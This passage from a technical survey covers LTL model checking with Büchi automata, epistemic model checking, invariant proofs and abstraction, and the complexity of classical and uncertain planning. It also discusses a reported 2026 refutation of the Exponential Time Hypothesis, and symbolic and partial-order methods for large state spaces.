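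Fairness assumptions also differ in strength. Under what Clarke and colleagues call justice, a process that is continuously ready to act from some point on must eventually act. Justice excludes the loop at b if we treat leaving as an action the person could take at every step. But suppose a trolley blocks the way out at every other step. The person is then never continuously able to leave, so staying forever does not violate justice. Excluding that run requires the stronger assumption that a process which is infinitely often able to act also acts infinitely often. EMC could handle justice but not this stronger assumption, although Clarke and colleagues described how to add it.

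### LTL by automata

An LTL formula can state fairness directly, as in (G F out) → F ward, but Clarke and colleagues rejected linear-time logic because model checking for it is PSPACE-complete. Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli replied in 1985 with an algorithm that takes time exponential in the length of the formula but linear in the size of the model, and argued that formulas are short enough for this to be acceptable. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, obtained the same result more simply by turning the formula into an automaton.

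The machine is a Büchi automaton, which Richard Büchi introduced in 1962 for his work on monadic second-order logic. It has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and it reads an infinite sequence one step at a time. The facts true at each step determine which transitions it may take. It accepts the sequence if it can read all of it while passing through accepting states infinitely often. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* describes this condition as a green light that turns on in accepting states and must do so infinitely many times.

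To check whether a model satisfies φ, the method goes through four steps:

1. **Negate the formula.** A run that satisfies ¬φ is a counterexample to φ.
2. **Translate** ¬φ into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it.
3. **Take the product** of the model and the automaton. Its states are pairs, and in each step the automaton reads the facts of the current model state while the model moves to a successor.
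4. **Search** for a reachable cycle that passes through an accepting state. If there is one, the path to it followed by endless repetition of the cycle is a counterexample. If there is none, every run satisfies φ.

The negation of F ward is G ¬ward. Its automaton has one state, q, which is accepting, and one transition, from q back to itself, which is available only when the robot is not at the ward. The product starts at (a, q) and can move to (b, q), which has a transition to itself and so forms an accepting cycle. The counterexample is the run a, b, b, b, ..., in which the person never leaves.

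With the fairness assumption, the formula is (G F out) → F ward and its negation is (G F out) ∧ (G ¬ward). The automaton now needs two states to keep track of the person. It moves to q₁, which is accepting, after reading a state where the person is out, and to q₀ after reading one where the person is in. It has no transition at all if the robot is at the ward. Starting from (a, q₀), the product is:

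| Pair | Successors |
|---|---|
| (a, q₀) | (b, q₁), (c, q₁) |
| (b, q₁) | (b, q₀), (c, q₀) |
| (b, q₀) | (b, q₀), (c, q₀) |
| (c, q₀) | (d, q₁) |
| (c, q₁) | (d, q₁) |
| (d, q₁) | (e, q₁) |
| (e, q₁) | none |

The loop at b remains as a loop from (b, q₀) to itself, but q₀ is not accepting. There is no other cycle, so no run violates the formula.

Step 1 negates φ before translating it because the alternative is harder: translating φ and then complementing its automaton, which means building one that accepts everything the first rejects. For deterministic automata on finite words, which never have a choice of transitions, complementing only requires swapping the accepting and non-accepting states. The swap fails for Büchi automata because a run can pass through both kinds of state infinitely often. Some Büchi automata also cannot be made deterministic first. For example, F G p has a two-state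 automaton that stays in one state and at some point switches to the other, where only p may follow, but it has no deterministic Büchi automaton. If it had one, that automaton would reach an accepting state after reading enough p's, and would reach one again after a single ¬p followed by enough p's. If this pattern continued, the states would eventually repeat, giving a cycle that contains both an accepting state and a ¬p. The automaton would therefore accept a sequence in which p fails infinitely often. General methods for complementing Büchi automata exist, but they add a second exponential increase in size to the one from the translation, whereas negating the formula adds only one symbol.

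### Where the exponential goes

The translation in step 2 reuses the tableau method. The automaton's states are essentially the tableau's candidate states, and its acceptance condition replaces the deletion of sets with unfulfilled promises. Vardi's later version first builds an alternating automaton, in which one transition can lead to several states at once, all of which must accept the rest of the sequence. This automaton has only about as many states as the formula has symbols. The exponential growth comes from converting it to a Büchi automaton, which has to keep track of sets of those states.

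If the model has m states and transitions in total and the formula has length l, the product has size at most m times an exponential in l. Searching the product for an accepting cycle takes time proportional to its size, so for a fixed formula the time is linear in the size of the model.

The problem is in PSPACE because the algorithm can search for a cycle by holding a few pairs at a time, without storing the whole product. Each pair takes about l + log m bits, and Savitch's method does the search in memory proportional to (l + log m)². The formula alone makes the problem PSPACE-hard. The model can be tiny, with one state for each symbol that a computer's memory cell can contain and a transition between every two states, including from each state to itself. Its runs can spell out any sequence of memory contents, cell by cell, and a formula of polynomial length can require that each content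 follow from the one before according to the computer's program. Some run then satisfies the formula exactly when a computation with polynomial memory succeeds.

Comparing validity with model checking on an explicit model shows what the change of question gained:

| Logic | Validity | Model checking | Time for model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | P-complete | linear in m and in l |
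| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | linear in m, exponential in l |
| CTL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | linear in m, exponential in l |

For CTL, checking a given model instead of proving a theorem provably reduces the time from exponential to polynomial. For LTL, the complexity class stays the same, but the automaton method takes time exponential only in the length of the property φ, whereas proving D → φ can take time exponential in the length of both φ and the system description D. Since D is usually thousands of times longer than φ, this difference matters more in practice than the complexity class does.

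Vardi estimates that turning the automata method into practical tools took more than a decade of further research. By 1995, two tools used it for LTL: SPIN, which lists states one at a time, and a version of SMV, which works on compressed sets of states. Robert Kurshan had independently developed a similar approach in the 1980s that used automata for both the system and its specification.

### Knowledge as a model to query

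The same choice between proof and evaluation arises inside an agent. Since John McCarthy's 1958 proposals, many AI researchers had stored a machine's knowledge as a collection of sentences and had a reasoning program derive what follows from them, as Green's QA3 did. In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*, Halpern and Vardi (1991) argued for representing the agent's knowledge as a model instead. One can then check whether the agent knows something by evaluating a formula in the model, without a proof.

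This requires a definition of knowledge that a program can evaluate. Usually, an agent is said to know φ in a state if φ is true in every state that looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot can sense its own location and the barrier but not the person. States b and c then look the same to it, because in both the robot is at the dock and the barrier is closed. In c the person is out, but the robot does not know this, because in b the person is in. The barrier rule tells the robot to wait in b and to drive in c, so a robot that cannot sense people cannot follow the rule. Checking the rule's graph for collisions would not have revealed this problem.

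The model has the clearest advantage in showing what the robot does not know. To show that the robot does not know the person is out, one only has to point to one state, b. With axioms, one has to show that "the person is out" does not follow from everything the robot knows, and also that the list of axioms is complete. In first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement follows from others.

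Evaluating formulas about knowledge is also fast when the model is already written out. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) proves that the problem is in P with a labelling argument like the one for CTL, since each further subformula takes one more pass over the model. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) extends the polynomial bound to several kinds of group knowledge, including common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

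The *Introduction* immediately warns against reading too much into its own result. A model for one agent and n basic facts may need 2ⁿ states, so thirty facts can require about a billion states, whereas a list of thirty axioms fits on a page. The procedure also doesn't check that the model is of the right kind, for instance that the "looks the same" relation is symmetric. Someone has to build the model correctly and, if the agent lives in a changing world, keep it up to date.

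The manifesto did well as a prediction about verification. *Logic Column 19* (2007) reports that theorem proving for logics of knowledge had been little used, partly because of its complexity, and that the proposal to switch to model checking became prominent. Work on systems of several agents followed, starting in the late 1990s. The evidence is weaker for the manifesto's broader claim about how an agent should store what it knows. A hospital robot that learns "every fire door closes at ten" can add that sentence to its axioms without knowing how many fire doors there are, whereas a finite model needs a list of the doors.

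### What proofs can do without a finite model

Researchers in theorem proving could point out that a model checker of this kind needs a finite graph, while programs use integers and lists of unlimited length, and designers often want a result for any number of components. Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* describes a trade-off in which model checking is automatic and produces counterexamples, but does not handle infinite-state systems in general. Deductive methods handle these systems, but they need human help and give little information about what went wrong when a proof fails.

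If the barrier rule covers N people instead of one, the robot waits until everyone is out. Any group of people may enter during the first step, so there are 2ᴺ possible states with the robot at the dock and the barrier closed. Adding the start state and the two states after the wait gives 2ᴺ + 3 states in total. For N = 1 these are the same five states as before, and for N = 20 there are 1,048,579. A model checker can check each value of N separately, but it can never finish checking all of them.

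A proof can cover them all. To show that a condition p is true in every reachable state, Uribe's general rule asks for a condition I, called an inductive invariant, such that:

- I is true in every initial state;
- every transition from a state where I is true leads to another such state;
- I implies p.

Here p is "if the robot is in the crossing, everyone is out". Trying I = p fails. In a state where the robot is in the crossing, everyone is out and the barrier is open, p is true, but someone can enter during the next step while the robot closes the barrier. The robot never reaches that state, so the failure does not show that the rule is unsafe, but the proof needs a stronger I, "if the robot is in the crossing, everyone is out and the barrier is closed". This is true at the start, when the robot is at the dock. The robot enters the crossing only when everyone is out and the barrier is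 closed, nobody can enter in the meantime, and its next step takes it to the ward. The three conditions therefore hold, and the proof does not depend on N.

The failed attempt also shows the method's weakness. A model checker would have determined whether the bad state was reachable, but with the prover, the user has to work out whether the system or the proof is at fault. Uribe notes that if p is true in every reachable state, a suitable invariant always exists. But finding it can be hard, and no algorithm can do so for all infinite-state systems.

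Similar methods cover requirements about what eventually happens. In *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, Vardi (1987) proposed combining a program with a second one that reads the first one's run and goes on forever only if that run is incorrect. The original program is correct exactly when the combination terminates, so known techniques for proving termination apply, even if the number of states is infinite.

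### Combining the two

The most direct way to combine the methods is to run a model checker on small cases before attempting a proof. For the crossing robot, checking N = 1 and N = 2 would quickly show that a rule like look-and-go fails, before anyone spends a long time searching for a proof that does not exist.

Abstraction goes further by replacing the N people with a single fact, "somebody is in the crossing". The 2ᴺ + 3 states then collapse into the original five, with b now meaning that at least one person is inside. The prover must show that the small graph simulates the large system, meaning that every initial state of the system corresponds to an initial state of the graph, and every transition of the system to a transition of the graph. The model checker finds that G ¬(crossing ∧ in) is true on the five states, and the prover's proof extends this result to every N.

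The transfer works only in one direction, because the small graph may allow runs that the system does not. A formula that is true on all runs of the graph is true on all runs of the system. But a counterexample in the graph may not be a run of the system, and a formula such as AG EF ward, which requires a path to exist, may be true of the graph only because of a path that the abstraction added.

Early on, people chose such abstractions by hand. Uribe credits Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi with the first automatic procedure for building them from a list of facts that the user supplies. From each abstract state, the theorem prover PVS tries to prove which facts must be true after the next step. If it cannot prove one, the procedure leaves that fact open, which makes the abstraction coarser but still sound. In the Stanford system STeP, a user can instead draw a diagram of how the system should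 behave. The prover then checks that the system's runs follow the diagram, and an algorithm checks that the diagram satisfies the formula. Uribe finds that, for infinite-state systems in general, the automatic methods are incomplete and the complete ones need a user's guidance, though machine-written proofs have since reduced the work this requires of the user.

A proof can remove a false alarm caused by an abstraction. Suppose at least one person leaves at every step while the barrier is closed and anyone is inside. The robot then always gets to the ward after waiting at most N steps. But the five-state graph still has the loop at b, because "somebody is in" can be true both before and after one of several people leaves, so the model checker reports that F ward fails. Adding facts such as "at most three people are inside" does not help for every N, since a larger crowd can always produce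 the same loop.

Dingel and Filkorn, whose procedure Uribe describes, deal with this by adding an assumption that excludes the false counterexample, checking again, and finally proving the assumption about the real system. Here the assumption is fairness, meaning that everyone is out infinitely often. It can be proved for this crowd because, once the barrier is closed, the number of people inside falls at every step until it reaches zero and then stays there, but it remains an assumption for the original person, who is free to stay.

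## How hard planning is: results since 1987

In classical planning, the start state is known and each action has one outcome. A plan therefore exists exactly when the CTL formula EF goal is true in the start state, so the labelling algorithm decides planning quickly on an explicit transition system. But a planner usually receives a compact description, such as a list of STRIPS actions, which can be exponentially shorter than the transition system. Helmert (2009) begins the lecture *Computational complexity of classical planning* by pointing out that planning takes polynomial time in the size of the transition system, but that the algorithms covered up to that point are not polynomial in the size of the description.

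### TWEAK and the limits of simple actions

The first influential results came from David Chapman, who had tried to copy an existing planner, NOAH. After three failed attempts, Chapman had a working program but could not tell why it worked. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), the basis for a 1987 article, Chapman replaced that program with TWEAK, a planner simple enough to prove correct.

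TWEAK leaves the order of steps open for as long as possible, so an unfinished plan stands for many orderings, often exponentially many. TWEAK must check whether a fact will be true at a given point in all of them. Chapman found a criterion for this that can be checked in polynomial time. Roughly, something earlier must make the fact true, and no step that might come in between may make it false. Kambhampati and Nau, in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, later found faults in the theory around this criterion. For instance, "necessarily true" and "not possibly false" are not equivalent for Chapman's plans.

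The criterion works only for actions as simple as those of STRIPS. Suppose block d has room for two blocks, and a plan contains three unordered steps that put a, b and c on d. Neither b nor c alone can fill d before a arrives, but together they can. A planner therefore has to check sets of steps, not just single steps, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of steps. Chapman proved that the question becomes NP-hard once an action's effects may depend on the situation.

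Chapman also proved that planning in general is undecidable, by encoding Turing machines as planning problems. Because the encoded problems need no backtracking, Chapman took the proof to show that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, not that the search for it is intricate. Kutluhan Erol and colleagues later traced the undecidability to the infinite supply of objects that TWEAK's language allows. Planning is decidable when the number of objects is finite.

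### Why STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, classified the complexity of the finite case, in which a state is defined by which of n facts are true. Actions are as in STRIPS, except that a precondition may also require facts to be false. An action's effects are the facts it adds and deletes.

The problem is in PSPACE because a shortest plan never visits a state twice and so has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm can guess the plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and a count of steps, which take about n bits each. Savitch's method then removes the guessing while keeping the space polynomial.

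For hardness, Bylander encoded a Turing machine whose tape has m cells. Some facts record which symbol each cell holds, and others record which cell the machine is reading and its control state. A third kind of fact, which the table calls a "ticket", records that a particular transition is under way. Suppose the machine, on reading x at cell i in state q, writes y, moves right and enters state r. Three actions imitate this:

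| Action | Precondition | Add | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| begin | machine at cell i in state q; cell i holds x | ticket for this transition | machine at cell i in state q |
| write | ticket; cell i holds x | cell i holds y | cell i holds x |
| move | ticket; cell i holds y | machine at the next cell in state r | ticket |

Another action adds the fact "accept" when the machine reaches an accepting configuration, and "accept" is the goal. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The number of actions is proportional to the number of transitions times the number of cells, so the translation is short whenever m is polynomial. Every problem in PSPACE therefore reduces to planning.

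Finding a shortest or minimum-cost plan is in the same complexity class as deciding whether any plan exists. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* lists all three problems as PSPACE-complete.

### A counter that needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps

The bound on the length of plans is tight. Take n facts b₁, …, bₙ, all false at the start, and read them as the digits of a binary number with b₁ as the last digit. For each i there is one action:

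- precondition: bᵢ is false and b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁ are all true
- add: bᵢ
- delete: b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁

This is ordinary binary counting, where adding one turns the last 0 into a 1 and every digit after it into a 0. The goal is to make all n facts true, and in every state before that, the only possible action is the one for the lowest false fact. With n = 3, the plan goes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, which takes seven steps. In general it takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With sixty facts, a robot performing a million actions per second would need about 36,500 years.

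It is easy to see that the counter reaches its goal, so the difficulty here is writing down the plan, which has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. A policy avoids this difficulty because a single line, "apply the only action available", generates every step.

### Restrictions that make planning easier

Bylander then looked for limits on the actions that would bring the cost down:

| Limit on every action | Deciding whether a plan exists |
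|---|---|
| two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| one effect, any preconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| one precondition, any effects | PSPACE-complete |
| no deletions | NP-complete |
| no deletions and only positive preconditions | polynomial |
| one effect and only positive preconditions | polynomial |
| one precondition, with a fixed limit on the number of goals | polynomial |
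| no preconditions | polynomial |

If actions cannot delete facts, a fact that becomes true stays true. Each useful step adds at least one fact, so a plan needs at most n steps, where n is the number of facts, and an algorithm can guess a plan and check it in polynomial time. The problem is still NP-hard, because 3-SAT can be translated into it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. In Bylander's translation, each variable has one action that sets it to "true" and another that sets it to "false", and the planner can take either only if it has not taken the other. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of these choices makes it true. The goal is to mark every clause.

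If preconditions must also be positive, no action can interfere with another. The planner applies every action it can until nothing changes, then checks whether the goal is true. Finding the *shortest* such plan remains NP-complete, even with one precondition and one effect per action, because it is hard to choose a small set of subgoals that serves many goals.

If each action has one effect and only positive preconditions, the planner can first make all the facts it needs true and then make the unwanted ones false. Bylander's example is a slightly modified world of toy blocks, where a planner can always unstack everything and then build the required towers from the table up.

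These limits are easy to break. Leave the person out of the crossing robot's model for a moment. Driving forward from the dock then has one precondition, that the robot is at the dock, and the only goal is the ward, so the problem belongs to a polynomial class. If the hospital adds that the robot may enter the crossing only when the barrier is closed, the action has two positive preconditions and two effects, which is already enough for PSPACE-completeness. (This particular robot stays easy, of course, since it has only six states.)

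Planning is NP-hard even when each action has only one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative, but whether this case is in NP has been an open question for three decades. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) investigates the question by running a satisfiability solver on small instances and by translating the problem into Petri nets, a model of concurrent systems, but does not settle it.

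Bylander found the results discouraging for planners meant to work in any domain, but doubted that restricting the language further would help, because it could then not describe interesting domains. Bylander expected progress from studying typical instances instead of the worst cases, and from methods designed for particular kinds of problem.

### What uncertainty costs

A delivery robot does not control the person in the crossing and may not see them. Each kind of uncertainty makes planning harder for a different reason.

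In the first case, actions can have several outcomes, but the agent always observes the resulting state. A strong plan must succeed after every outcome. An algorithm can find one by labelling the goal states and working backwards, labelling each state from which some action leads only to labelled states. There are 2ⁿ states, so this takes exponential time. Guessing a single path is no longer enough, because the plan must cover every outcome, and Savitch's method fails because different runs need not share a halfway state.

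No substantially faster algorithm exists in general. An alternating machine has two kinds of step: those where one continuation must succeed and those where every continuation must succeed. The planner's choice of action can simulate the first kind, and an uncertain outcome can simulate the second. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that alternating machines with polynomial memory decide exactly the problems in EXPTIME. Planning with full observation is therefore EXPTIME-complete, a result that goes back to Michael Littman's 1997 work on probabilistic planning. Finding strong cyclic plans, for which later researchers developed practical algorithms, has the same complexity.

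Now suppose that the agent observes nothing. It needs one fixed sequence of actions that works whatever happens, which researchers call a conformant plan. Say that a person in the crossing always leaves within one step once the barrier is closed. A blind robot can then close the barrier, wait once and drive forward twice. The planner follows the set of states the robot might be in, its belief state:

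1. At the start, the only possible state is (dock, out, open).
2. After closing the barrier, the person may be in or out: (dock, in, closed) or (dock, out, closed).
3. After one wait, only (dock, out, closed) is left.
4. Driving forward twice leads to (crossing, out, closed) and then (ward, out, closed).

The robot's 12 states give 4,095 non-empty belief states, and in general 2ⁿ states give about 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Storing one belief state can take 2ⁿ bits. Because the plan does not branch, an algorithm can still guess it step by step, but the algorithm now needs exponential memory to keep track of the belief state.

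Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved in 1999 that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete. The lower bound requires a description with only polynomially many facts to simulate a machine with 2ⁿ cells. Jussi Rintanen's proof does this by tracking a single cell. The state stores that cell's contents and its n-bit address, which the agent does not know. At each step, the plan must specify which symbol the machine is reading, and it fails if the machine is at the tracked cell and the symbol is wrong. Because the plan has to work for every possible address, it must be right about all 2ⁿ cells.

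Most real agents observe some of the state but not all of it. If a lamp shows whether the crossing is occupied, the robot can tell the two possibilities in step 2 apart, waiting if the crossing is occupied and driving if it is clear. The planner then has to handle both sets of states and branching. Rintanen proved in 2004 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

| What the agent observes | What the planner follows | Does the plan branch? | Complexity |
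|---|---|---|---|
| one outcome per action, so nothing to observe | one state | no | PSPACE |
| several outcomes, full observation | one state | yes | EXPTIME |
| several outcomes, no observation | a set of states | no | EXPSPACE |
| several outcomes, partial observation | a set of states | yes | 2EXPTIME |

Planning is computationally easier with full observation than with none, even though the plan branches, because the planner only has to track one state at a time.

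Adding probabilities removes the last bound on the length of a plan. Suppose that the robot cannot see, that a person enters with probability ½ while the barrier closes, and that a person inside leaves with probability ½ at each later step. After k waits, the probability that someone is still inside is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is below one per cent after six waits. Each further wait lowers this probability and produces a new belief state, so the argument that a long plan must repeat a belief state no longer applies.

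The answer is easy to compute in this example, but it is not computable in general. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold if the number of steps is unlimited. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a word and move to a random state after each letter. It was already known that no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some word with a probability above a given threshold. If each letter stands for an action, a word is a plan for an agent that observes nothing. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many plans remain.

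### Lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A completeness result gives little information about actual running time. No one has ruled out a planner that needs only about 2 to the power √n steps for n facts, rather than 2ⁿ. For 10,000 facts, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

To rule out such savings, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2ᶜⁿ. The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where clauses have up to k members. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2⁽¹⁻ᵋ⁾ⁿ, so no fixed saving in the exponent works for all k.

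In 2016 Meysam Aghighi, Christer Bäckström and colleagues used ETH to derive nearly matching upper and lower bounds for the time planning takes. Bylander's translation of 3-SAT, which uses two facts per variable and one per clause, shows how such a lower bound arises. A known result lets us assume that the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables n, so the number of facts v is too. A planner that ran in time 2ᵒ⁽ᵛ⁾, meaning that its exponent grows more slowly than v, would then solve 3-SAT in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ and contradict ETH. Searching all the states takes about 2ᵛ time, so if ETH is true, no planner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

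### The refutation of October 2026

ETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation found by one of its AI models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later, Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core an internal model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs that the program Lean can check. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since reduced the argument to a self-contained paper of 18 pages.

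The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n)) times a polynomial, where c is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so ETH fails. SETH also fails, because it implies ETH.

The theorem "if ETH is true, planning takes time 2ᶜᵛ" is still correct, but it no longer establishes this bound for planning, though the bound may well be true. Using the new algorithm for planning would require translating planning into k-SAT, and the usual translation needs a copy of every fact for every step of the plan. Even without deletions, v facts and up to v steps give about v² variables, which makes the algorithm slower than a search through all 2ᵛ states. With deletions, the plan can have exponentially many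 steps. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ time.

Bylander's machine encoding gives another argument for the bound. For a fixed machine, the number of facts is proportional to the number of tape cells. A planner that ran in time 2ᵒ⁽ᵛ⁾ would therefore let us simulate every machine with m cells in time 2ᵒ⁽ᵐ⁾, which is much more than a fast algorithm for k-SAT provides. If no such simulation is possible, the lower bound for planning holds even if k-SAT has a fast algorithm, but this assumption is unproved too.

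In verification, SETH mainly supported claims that some polynomial algorithms are close to the best possible. Suppose a robot enters one of N corridors at random, each corridor leads to some of a hospital's rooms, and N kinds of medicine are each stored in some of the rooms. The problem is to decide whether, for every medicine, the robot can be sure of reaching a room that has it. The answer is no exactly when, for some corridor and some medicine, the corridor leads to no room that has the medicine. The obvious method makes N² comparisons, checking every corridor against every medicine. This problem is equivalent to the orthogonal vectors problem, and SETH implied that no algorithm solves it in time N²⁻ᵋ once the number of rooms grows faster than log N. Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues published quadratic lower bounds of this kind in 2018 for explicit models with chance or an opponent.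 SETH no longer supports those bounds, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

Similarly, the evidence of Demri and colleagues that the number of components k must stay in the exponent of nᵏ depends on an assumption weaker than ETH. ETH implies this assumption, but the refutation of ETH does not settle whether it is true.

The completeness results in this section and the earlier ones would hold even if ETH were false, because their proofs use only algorithms and reductions, not ETH. 3-SAT would still be NP-complete, and 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ can still grow much faster than any polynomial.

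The new algorithm is also no help in solving actual formulas. If we take the unknown constant to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, while older algorithms for 3-SAT already achieve about 0.39n. Even this estimate is optimistic. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's own parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

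Most practical solvers get their speed from a different method, conflict-driven clause learning. The solver assigns values to variables until it reaches a contradiction, identifies which assignments caused it, and adds a clause that rules out that combination. On formulas from real designs, a few such clauses often eliminate most of the search, although the worst case remains exponential. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat this method. Planners that translate their problems into satisfiability will therefore keep using their current solvers.

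## 1986 to 2011: methods for state spaces too large to list

The labelling algorithm and the automata method take time linear in the size of the transition system, but that size grows exponentially with the number of components. If a hundred people use the crossing, the robot's model has 3 × 2 × 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 7.6 × 10³⁰. A program that listed a billion states per second would need about 240 trillion years to list them all. The description of the model still fits on a page, because all hundred people follow the same rule.

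Model checking is PSPACE-complete for compact models, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them. Between 1986 and 2011, researchers instead developed methods that use regularities real systems often have.

### Sets of states as formulas

A program can store a set of states as a formula that is true in exactly those states, instead of listing them one by one. The formula dock ∧ closed stands for 2¹⁰⁰ states of the large crossing model, because it places no condition on the people. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recount that in autumn 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that model checking could use such formulas throughout.

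McMillan used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), for which Randal Bryant had published efficient algorithms in 1986. A BDD is a decision tree that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in 0 or 1, with identical subtrees merged and without any test whose two branches lead to the same place. For a given order, each formula has exactly one such diagram, so a program can tell immediately whether two formulas represent the same set.

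The diagram for the condition "if the robot is in the crossing, everyone is out" first tests whether the robot is in the crossing. If it is not, the diagram ends in 1. Otherwise the diagram tests the hundred people in turn, ending in 0 as soon as one of them is in the crossing and in 1 if none is. These 101 tests describe a set of about 5 × 10³⁰ states.

The transition relation also becomes a diagram, R(v, v′), where v stands for the variables now and v′ for the same variables one step later. The states with a successor in a set Z are then those that satisfy

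∃v′ (R(v, v′) ∧ Z(v′)).

To eliminate a variable x after "there exists", the program joins two copies of the formula with "or", one with x = 0 and the other with x = 1. EF goal is the least fixpoint of goal ∨ EX Z, meaning the smallest set Z that equals this expression. To find it, the program starts with Z empty and repeatedly replaces Z with the value of goal ∨ EX Z until Z stops changing. These are the same rounds as in the labelling algorithm, but each operation handles a whole set of states.

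The search can also run forwards. Under the barrier rule with a hundred people, it finds these states:

| Round | New states | Number of new states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock ∧ open ∧ everyone out | 1 |
| 2 | dock ∧ closed | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 3 | crossing ∧ closed ∧ everyone out | 1 |
| 4 | ward ∧ closed ∧ everyone out | 1 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

The robot is in the crossing only in round 3, when everyone is out, so the rule is safe.

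In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), the journal version of a 1990 conference paper, Burch, Clarke and colleagues verified models of a pipelined circuit with more than 10²⁰ states. According to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, later refinements raised the record above 10¹²⁰. A large state count does not show that a problem was hard, since the table above covers about 10³⁰ states and anyone can check it by hand.

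Better evidence comes from errors that people had missed. Clarke and Schlingloff describe a check of the draft Futurebus+ standard, which included a protocol for keeping data consistent across several processors' caches. Researchers translated the protocol's roughly 300 Boolean attributes and their rules into about 2,300 lines of input for SMV, McMillan's BDD-based model checker. They required that whenever two processors can read an item, their copies agree. SMV found a run that violates this requirement. One processor holds the only cached copy of an item, and another requests the item to change it. The memory supplies the item, but the first processor postpones discarding its own copy. Because the protocol still treats the first processor as the sole owner, that processor can change its copy, and the two copies then differ. The fix was to mark the old copy as shared as soon as the processor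 postpones discarding it.

The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose a hospital has twenty crossings, each with one person and one barrier, and the condition is that at some crossing the person is in and the barrier is open. If the diagram tests each person next to the matching barrier, it needs 40 tests. If it tests all the people before any of the barriers, it needs 2,097,150, because it must keep a separate branch for every combination of people. Some formulas have large diagrams under every order. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis give the example of the middle digit of a product of two n-bit numbers, whose diagram is exponential in n.

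A search can also be long even when the diagrams are small. In the planning problem that counts in binary, every set of states the search reaches has a small diagram, but the search takes 2ⁿ rounds. Burch and colleagues proposed computing the relation for two steps, then four, then eight, which can reduce the number of rounds exponentially. But the diagrams for these relations may become too large.

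### Leaving out equivalent orders

SPIN, Gerard Holzmann's model checker, lists states one at a time but avoids exploring multiple runs that differ only in the order of unrelated events. Suppose ten robots in separate wards each switch on a lamp, one robot at a time. They can do this in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states in total. Every order ends with all the lamps on, so a check of the final state needs only one order and its 11 states.

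This technique is partial-order reduction. Two actions are independent if neither can disable the other and both orders lead to the same state. SPIN uses a version by Doron Peled, which explores only a subset of the possible actions in each state. The subset must meet four conditions:

- It is empty only if no action is possible.
- On any run of the full model from this state, no action that depends on a member of the subset happens before some member of the subset does.
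- If the subset omits a possible action, none of its members changes a fact in the formula.
- If an action is possible somewhere on a cycle, the subset at some state of that cycle includes it, so the search cannot postpone the action forever.

The formula must also avoid the operator X, because the reduction does not preserve what happens at exactly the next step.

If the requirement is that lamp 1 is never on while lamp 2 is off, the order of those two lamps' actions matters. SPIN can still fix the order of the other eight actions and then explore both orders of these two, which takes 12 states. Checking the second condition exactly could require the full search that the method is meant to avoid, so tools use simpler tests that guarantee it, such as whether an action uses only its own process's variables.

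Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis consider partial order reduction one of the most successful techniques for concurrent software, whose processes mostly run independently. Burch and colleagues point out that it does not help when all components move at once. In the crossing model, the robot and the person move during the same step, so there are no alternative orders to leave out.

### Searching for a run of k steps

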